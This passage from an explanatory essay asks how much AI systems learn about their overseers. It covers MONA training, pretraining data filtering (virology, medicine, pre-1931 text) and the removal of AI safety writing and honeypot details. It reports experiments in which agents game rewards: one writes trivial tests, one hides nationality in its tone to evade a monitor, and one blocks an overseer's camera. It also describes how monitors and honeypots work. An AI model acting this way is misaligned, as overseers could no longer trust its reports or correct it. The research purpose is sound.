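where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The second term does the work of the 90 points that a planner awarded for keeping the bay clear. It must rest on what the overseer expects, and not on what actually happens after the action.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way, unlike one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, for instance by convincing a human rater that the action will turn out well.

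The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three settings, with the same rewards in each case. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote the program and earned points for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program would pass. Its score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but did better on the held-back tests.

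In another setting, a language model assessed invented loan applications. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to encode the nationality in its tone, describing, for example, an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and was about as good as possible without the nationality.

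The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the designers intended the agent to deliver only one. An agent that planned over the whole game learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice, while the MONA agent delivered one box. When the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera.

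These experiments measured what the agents did, not what they knew about their overseers, and the approver was always a language model or a formula, never a person. So they can't settle whether MONA replaces a model of the world with a model of the approver. However, in the loan experiment, the researchers once reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake. This rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it. They think it already tended to avoid the subject before this training. It therefore probably evaded the monitor without learning anything specific about it.

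The mathematics suggests that MONA partly replaces learning about the world with learning about the approver. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approver's estimates are perfect, the resulting policy is as good as the best long-term one. A scheduler that learns these estimates is learning about the warehouse through the approver. But if the approver mistakenly thinks that next month's delivery is cancelled, the scheduler scores highest by filling the bay. It therefore does best by learning what the approver believes about the world, including the mistakes.

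The scheduler no longer gains by knowing when an inspector will walk past, because the reward for its present move doesn't include the result of that inspection. But it does gain by knowing what its approver likes. Suppose the approver gives a careful plan 0.8 points and a careless but well-presented plan 0.9. A scheduler that can't predict this and chooses the careful plan has a regret of 11 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent one-step tricks, such as a chatbot telling users what they already believe. They note that letting a system explain its action before the approver scores it can make these tricks more likely. They advise designers to use the largest steps that overseers can still evaluate accurately. This also follows from the rule about judgement, because a system gains little from modelling the mistakes of an accurate approver.

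MONA may also reduce performance. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the top Go player Lee Sedol, partly through a move that experts at first thought was a mistake. An approver who thought the same wouldn't have rewarded the move, so a MONA system would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues think the method is unnecessary for present systems, and propose it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

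Approval based on outcomes would reduce that drawback, since it could reward good moves that nobody understands, but it also brings the original problem back. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval. The model in training soon learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy acted on it. Approval that depends only on the overseer's expectations therefore protects best against multi-step tricks, but it also makes the reward depend most on the overseer.

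In a follow-up experiment, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approver in the camera game with fallible classifiers trained to judge whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the trick. In the original results, the ordinary agent used the trick in 91.5 per cent of games, and the MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. With Heath's best trained approver, the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of games. Heath attributes the low rate to short training, since the pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the game has probably not learned its approver's weaknesses, so the absence of tricks is not yet reassuring.

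### What oversight teaches a system

Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, discussed a closely related problem with Garrabrant in 2021. He began by arguing that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, not on the source of its feedback. On this view, researchers could use human feedback to train an excellent AI physicist that knew little about humans.

Garrabrant replied that overseers who check a system's reasoning pass on information about themselves, even if the subject is physics. Shah agreed and made the point more precise. Feedback on results can be largely independent of people, because a prediction in physics is right or wrong whoever checks it. Feedback on the reasoning process depends on people unless there is a correct standard of reasoning independent of human habits, which he doubted. He guessed that for physics, feedback on the process might increase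 the information about people tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For sales or marketing, it might add 1 per cent, because the work already involves so much knowledge of people.

This became Shah's main objection to avoiding human models. People can't oversee how a system reasons without teaching it something about how they judge reasoning, so a designer who insists on keeping the system ignorant of people has to give up that oversight. Shah thought such oversight could make AI much safer. Without it, a system might have to develop its own ways of reasoning through a process like evolution, and could arrive at methods that no one understands.

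Garrabrant agreed that this was a danger, but he thought it was a different kind of danger from the one posed by systems that model people, and he wasn't sure which was greater. He was also much more pessimistic about oversight. If overseers can't tell whether a system is honestly trying to satisfy them or manipulating them, their feedback teaches it about people and provides little protection.

He also suggested a way to keep some oversight. In one method, iterated amplification, people break hard problems into easier ones and a system learns from how they do it. Garrabrant thought that if the people followed strict enough procedures, well-intentioned aliens could replace them and the method would work about as well. The system would then learn how to divide up a problem rather than what people are like. A participant in the discussion objected that some information about the people would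 still reach the system, even if they were only solving equations. Garrabrant accepted this in theory, but hoped that the system could do something valuable before that information mattered.

Shah considered the approach with human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. They disagreed mostly about whether oversight can work, which neither could demonstrate. But they agreed that work like physics requires less knowledge of people than work like marketing, and for that reason Shah favoured steering AI towards work like physics. The inspection example supports them on this narrower point. A physics system rewarded only for correct predictions gains nothing from a model of its overseers, but it does gain from one if they also score how it reasons.

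### People in the training data

A system can also need to model people when no one judges its work. Karvonen's chess network learned to predict the next character in records of human games, and players of different strength choose different moves. Suppose strong players make a certain move 90 per cent of the time and weak players 30 per cent. If the two groups are equally common, a network that ignores strength can at best predict 60 per cent for everyone. Estimating each player's strength from earlier moves improves the predictions.

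Karvonen tested for this with Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength. A probe of the network's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3 per cent on an untrained network, so it can extract some of the signal without the network being trained. When he used a probe to predict the actual rating, the average error was 150 points for the trained network and 215 for an untrained one. Most of the players had similar ratings, so even a crude guess would have a fairly low average error.

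The estimate affects how the network plays. Karvonen found a pattern of activations associated with strong players and added it to the network's activations during games against the weakest setting of Stockfish. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's share of wins from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, and subtracting the pattern lowered it to 5.9 per cent. He suggests that after a random opening the network is probably predicting the moves of weak players, because the position looks like one from their games. From the normal starting position, adding the pattern made little difference.

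A warehouse scheduler that learns by predicting human dispatchers' decisions has a reason to work out which dispatcher is on duty and how careful that dispatcher is. The dispatchers are part of its task because it has to predict their decisions.

Information can also be spread across many records, none of which contains it alone. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave language models the distances between known cities and a place labelled only with a number, such as "City 50337". One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third normally determines the location. Each training example gave one noisy distance, always to a city at least 2,000 kilometres away. After fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples for each of five places, GPT-3.5 could often answer questions about the country the place was in or the food people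 eat there, without seeing the examples again or writing out any reasoning.

The models succeeded at similar tasks with biased coins, mathematical functions and logical formulas. In the coin task, a model trained only on single tosses could later state whether the coin was biased. But the ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, and GPT-3.5 failed entirely on some functions. GPT-4 did better on every task that both models were tested on. Both are old, so newer models may be more reliable.

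In the city experiment, the model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to work out that the label referred to it. A system with no knowledge of geography could have located the place relative to the other cities, but could not have named its food. Likewise, a scheduler trained only on cart delays might notice that something stops carts on certain mornings. It would need to know about inspectors already, as a scheduler built from a language model does, to infer that the cause is an inspector with a boss to satisfy.

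Later research extends the finding to the training process. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which language models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour could then describe it. It also cites evidence that models learn more from sources that fit the rest of their training data than from sources that conflict with it. A model that can do both could, in principle, infer what its trainers want and how far to believe what they tell it. The experiments don't show that current models do this.

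### How far inference could go

In his short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky makes the extreme claim that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It would consider general relativity a possible theory of gravity, though it might still prefer Newton's.

In the story, an unusually clever human civilisation receives a grid of about four million bits from flickering stars. Over decades, and with a few more grids, its scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Much later, the senders try to teach them the word for "rock". The scientists conclude that the senders have underestimated them, work out the senders' psychology and eventually persuade the senders to give them access to the senders' internet. The story is an extreme form of Garrabrant's worry, because the humans learn about the senders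 from the lessons.

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits on what can be inferred from data. Each new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He thinks these limits are far beyond what any human civilisation has reached. His standard of comparison is a procedure that checks every computable hypothesis, which would need infinite computing power.

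A rough calculation shows how little a video of the falling apple reveals. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre. In each frame the apple falls about 11 pixels further than it did in the one before, and rounding each position to the nearest pixel can shift that figure by up to 2. So three frames give the acceleration to within about a fifth. Relativity changes the fall by roughly one part in a billion, which over these frames is less than the width of an atom. The frames therefore can't favour Einstein over Newton, however intelligent the system, and a superintelligence would have to think of relativity because the mathematics is simple. Yudkowsky claims no more than this, but it means the data limit which theories a system can confirm much more than which ones it can think of.

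Present systems infer far less from data than is theoretically possible. The network that learned to predict planets from 10 million simulated orbits didn't find Newton's law, and GPT-3.5 needed thousands of distances to locate a city when three exact ones would have located it. Later systems may do much better, but both results are evidence against assuming that a little data is always enough.

The important quantity for a system's overseers is the number of bits needed to describe their habits. Suppose the scheduler has reason to think that the inspector comes every fifth day, but doesn't know which day the cycle starts. There are only five possibilities, or about 2.3 bits, and the scheduler can find the right one from at most four days of records. If the inspector instead decides at random each day, with a 20 per cent chance of coming, a calendar of 250 days contains about 180 bits, and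 records of past inspections don't help to predict the next one. Designers can randomise the timing of inspections in this way, but not the overseers' standards, because a system can learn to do good work from their judgements only if those judgements follow a pattern.

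## Withholding data instead of narrowing tasks

Much of what a system could learn about an inspector comes from its training data, which developers choose. They can remove the inspection rotas from the scheduler's training records and still let it do as many jobs as customers want, which avoids the commercial disadvantage of a narrow product.

Narrowing a system's tasks reduces what it needs to know but doesn't remove what it has already learned. For example, the simple scheduler had learned to add 5 minutes for an inspector, and fine-tuning on night shifts never changed that number. If the developers had deleted every record of an inspected shift before pretraining, the number would have kept its starting value. With a starting value of 0, the scheduler would add nothing to its estimate when an inspector arrived. Withholding data therefore directly limits what the scheduler learns, however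 wide its range of work.

Withholding data does little to keep an AI from learning facts that its job rewards it for knowing. Even with the inspection calendar deleted, for example, a scheduler could still gain points by predicting inspections. If its trainers then reward it day by day, it can learn from the rewards which days are risky and rebuild the calendar.

### Removing part of biology

Most research on withholding data aims to keep dangerous science from people who might misuse a model, so the evidence about overseers is indirect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages. They tried to keep the models from learning information related to biological weapons, and tested this with questions on harmless but closely related topics in virology and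 genetics.

Their filter began with a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 of the terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, stayed in the training data. The strictest version of the filter deleted all the others. A milder version used a classifier, a small neural network trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to select which of them to delete. The process added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmless.

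Training ended with a shorter phase on 50 billion tokens that contained more science, and the researchers could filter each phase differently.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Dangerous topics, choosing from a list | Dangerous topics, each answer judged separately | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
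| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on the multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics. Filtering reduced the models' scores to about that level when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. When they could compare the answers, they scored about 10 points higher than guessing, perhaps because the answers contain clues. On the original version of this test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but some clues may remain. Scores on general tests barely changed, and two of the filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one.

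The filtered models also stayed ignorant through further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the withheld kind of text, over 10,000 steps, and they resisted learning it far better than models with other safeguards. Fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, and it soon stopped working even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary and unrelated to biology. The same ordinary text didn't teach the filtered models what they had missed. A developer can therefore fine-tune a filtered general model for a narrow job, and this shouldn't bring back what the filter kept out.

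Supplying the facts in the prompt was much more effective. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models each summary with its question. The filtered models did well because they could still read a passage and use it. Circuit breaking could stop a model from using the summary, but no defence withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

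### Larger models and leaked text

Anthropic's experiment found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Accuracy was already close to chance without the filter, so the test could hardly have shown a large drop.

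The experiment also showed how hard it is to define which data to remove. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a test on artificial examples did not help when the team used it as a second check on real ones. The filtered model did slightly better on the harmful questions than an unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

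A document about something else can also contain a few sentences of dangerous material. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little of its biology. Restoring its medical skill took 13 times as much medical text as restoring the skill of a model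 whose medical knowledge had been erased after training by a leading method.

Both factors grew with model size, which suggests that filtering will work better on larger systems, but only relative to unfiltered models of the same size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and noted that the larger models were still better at the withheld subjects in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more to a designer who wants a system to be ignorant of its overseers, because the system can exploit an inspector's habits whether or not an unfiltered model would know them better.

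Leaked text may explain part of this. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that labelling data is expensive and that larger models learn from fewer examples, so a small amount of mislabelled text could restore a capability. Suppose 10,000 documents describe one kind of inspection and a filter catches 98 per cent of them. The remaining 200 might be too few for a small model to learn from but enough for a large one. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering might stop improving, and then get worse, in models larger than those they tested.

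Roland and colleagues tried a method that depends less on accurate labels. During training they directed most of what the model learned about each sensitive subject into a separate module, which they could later delete. When half of the training data had no labels, deleting the module removed more of the model's knowledge of the subject than filtering did. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

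Researchers disagree about how long withholding data keeps a model ignorant. *DETER* (2026) reports tests on medical text with models of up to about a billion parameters. At the largest size, a model pretrained on data filtered to remove medical text needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of a short novel, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. Also pushing the model away from medical text during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text.

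That is tiny beside the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. The experiments differ in subject and model size, but what they measured probably matters too. A model can predict medical articles better once it has picked up their vocabulary and style, while answering exam questions takes particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues consider even their own figure modest, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be good data, since the collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. An inspector's routine would fit on a page, so data would hardly be an obstacle to teaching it.

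### Models that stop at an early date

Removing one branch of biology leaves nearly all the other training data in place. Training a model only on old text removes the whole modern world, which is a harder test of whether general skill survives. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design, with the same amount of computation, on modern web pages.

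The old-text model performed about as well as its twin on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the poor quality of the training text, which software had transcribed from scans of old books and newspapers. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on the raw transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

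Models of this type can also learn a little of a skill that didn't exist when their training texts were written. Levine and colleagues showed them a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones. These models solved far fewer problems than ones trained on the web, and every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, a model took a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

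Other projects suggest that the result isn't limited to one model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, reported reasonable language understanding from a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on only 54 billion tokens of older text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes another family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. All these models are far smaller than leading commercial systems, so they can't be used to determine how much a cutoff would reduce performance at that scale.

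Filtering by date shows how hard it is to keep facts out of a model. A cutoff date is about as clear as a filtering rule can be, and Levine and colleagues built a classifier to enforce one, but their 13-billion-parameter model still had knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Modern documents can carry the wrong date, and old books can have modern introductions and footnotes. A rule such as "nothing that reveals how inspectors think" would be much harder to apply.

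More information entered the model after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used a modern language model to grade its answers while training it to converse, and they accept that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to its period. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the style of a list article. Feedback from an overseer can thus restore some of the information that developers removed from the training text.

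### Removing text about AI

Writing about AI safety contains some of the most useful information about overseers for a system built from a language model. This writing describes honeypots, which are traps that tempt a system to misbehave while its overseers watch, and explains how monitors read a model's written reasoning. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could remove such material and expect their results to carry over to it. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work.

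In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien wrote that he was measuring how much discussion of AI safety common datasets contain because he wanted to train models without it. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that the loss would be acceptable, since such writing is a tiny fraction of datasets with trillions of tokens. It also suggests training on plausible but subtly wrong safety research to mislead a system that turned against its developers. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar with false biology and found no convincing benefit. Training on the false documents often raised the scores of models trained on filtered data on the dangerous topics.

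Experiments on training models with text about AI have so far shown more about how the models behave than about what they know. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models useful and safe weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

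The results on biology may not be a good guide here. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Other teams found that removing toxic text sometimes made models less robust after safety training. Filtering might therefore remove a model's knowledge of how a monitoring system works but leave its readiness to evade monitors, which is a tendency. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good examples can change a tendency a great deal.

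Ignorance could also make a system harder to correct. A model that has never read about reward hacking might stumble on a trick during training and be rewarded for it. It would have less context for recognising that its developers would reject the trick, so the reward might teach it a broader lesson. Removing writing about how to cheat would also remove most writing about whether an AI has acted well.

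Rathi and Radford's experiment on refusals is mildly reassuring about this. They trained their filtered models to decline medical questions, and the model that had seen no medical tokens declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. To do this, it only had to recognise that a subject was unfamiliar. The filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers can probably teach such a model to avoid a whole subject but not to treat parts of it differently.

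### How the two methods compare

Deleting a fact from a dataset can leave its effects in the remaining data. Suppose an inspector comes every Tuesday and slows each cart by five minutes, and the developers of a cart scheduler delete every mention of inspections but keep the delays. If 50 carts run each day and their delays typically vary by 10 minutes, a single day's average is accurate to about 1.4 minutes, so the slow Tuesdays will stand out within a few weeks. A scheduler built from a language model could then infer the cause, since such models can combine facts scattered across many records. Narrowing the task leaves the same traces in any data the system uses, but gives it less reason to detect them.

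Search tools widen the difference between withholding data and narrowing tasks. Customers expect general systems to search the web and read company files, and the test with summaries in the prompt implies that a filtered system can use a withheld fact as soon as it finds it. O'Brien warns developers against treating filtering as a robust solution for this reason, and doubts that it will hold up as models improve. A narrow scheduler rarely needs a search tool, so its owner can leave it out. Filtering still has some value in systems with search tools because, as Rathi and Radford point out, a system that hasn't learned a subject has to look things up or reason at length, which gives monitors more to read.

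Withholding data reduces a system's abilities much less than narrowing its tasks does, at least for subjects with clear boundaries. General scores barely changed in the biology experiments, whereas a narrowed system loses every job outside the chosen one. Knowledge of people has no clear boundaries, because history, law and fiction all describe people judging one another's work. A virology filter can leave those subjects in, but a filter for knowledge of people would have to remove them. That would damage the system's understanding of ordinary requests, such as a warehouse manager asking a scheduler to "tidy the bay before the visit".

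Withholding data also gives developers more ways to check the result. They can search the training data for a fact and measure how well the model predicts text about it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) recommends comparing those predictions with a control model's, because some text is hard for any model to predict. The best control is a model trained the same way on unfiltered data, which means paying for a second training run. O'Brien and colleagues spent up to $476,000 on computing for their pretraining runs, and the leading systems cost far more. Developers can also fine-tune the model on a subject. If it picks the subject up unusually fast, it may have already learned some of it.

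None of these tests proves ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks set only a lower limit on what a stronger attack could extract. A good score on a narrow job is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't measure what else the system knows. The exception is a narrow system trained from scratch in a simulator, because a designer can read the simulator's code.

### What developers can hide about overseers

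Details of specific oversight procedures are the easiest facts to withhold. They include the dates of unannounced inspections, the rows of pallets that inspectors skip, the instructions given to an automated monitor, and which test tasks are traps. Few documents contain these details, and the overseers wrote most of them, so they can keep those documents off the web and out of training logs. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best on this kind of knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small source.

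Published methods are harder to hide. After researchers describe a type of honeypot, the description spreads through summaries, news reports and discussions. A blocklist will miss many of these because they don't use its terms. When a system escapes its controls, people write more about it. Overseers can keep using a published method while withholding the details of their own version, such as which files are bait.

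Developers can't realistically hide from a model the fact that people check work. A model trained only on text from before 1931 would have read nothing about testing AI, but it would still have read about schoolteachers, bank auditors and factory inspectors in books and newspapers. Training also reveals that people check work whenever a person's judgement decides the score.

Overseers may not want to hide how often inspections happen anyway. A scheduler that believed nobody ever checked would hurry every day, so withholding the dates improves its work only if it roughly knows how often the inspector comes.
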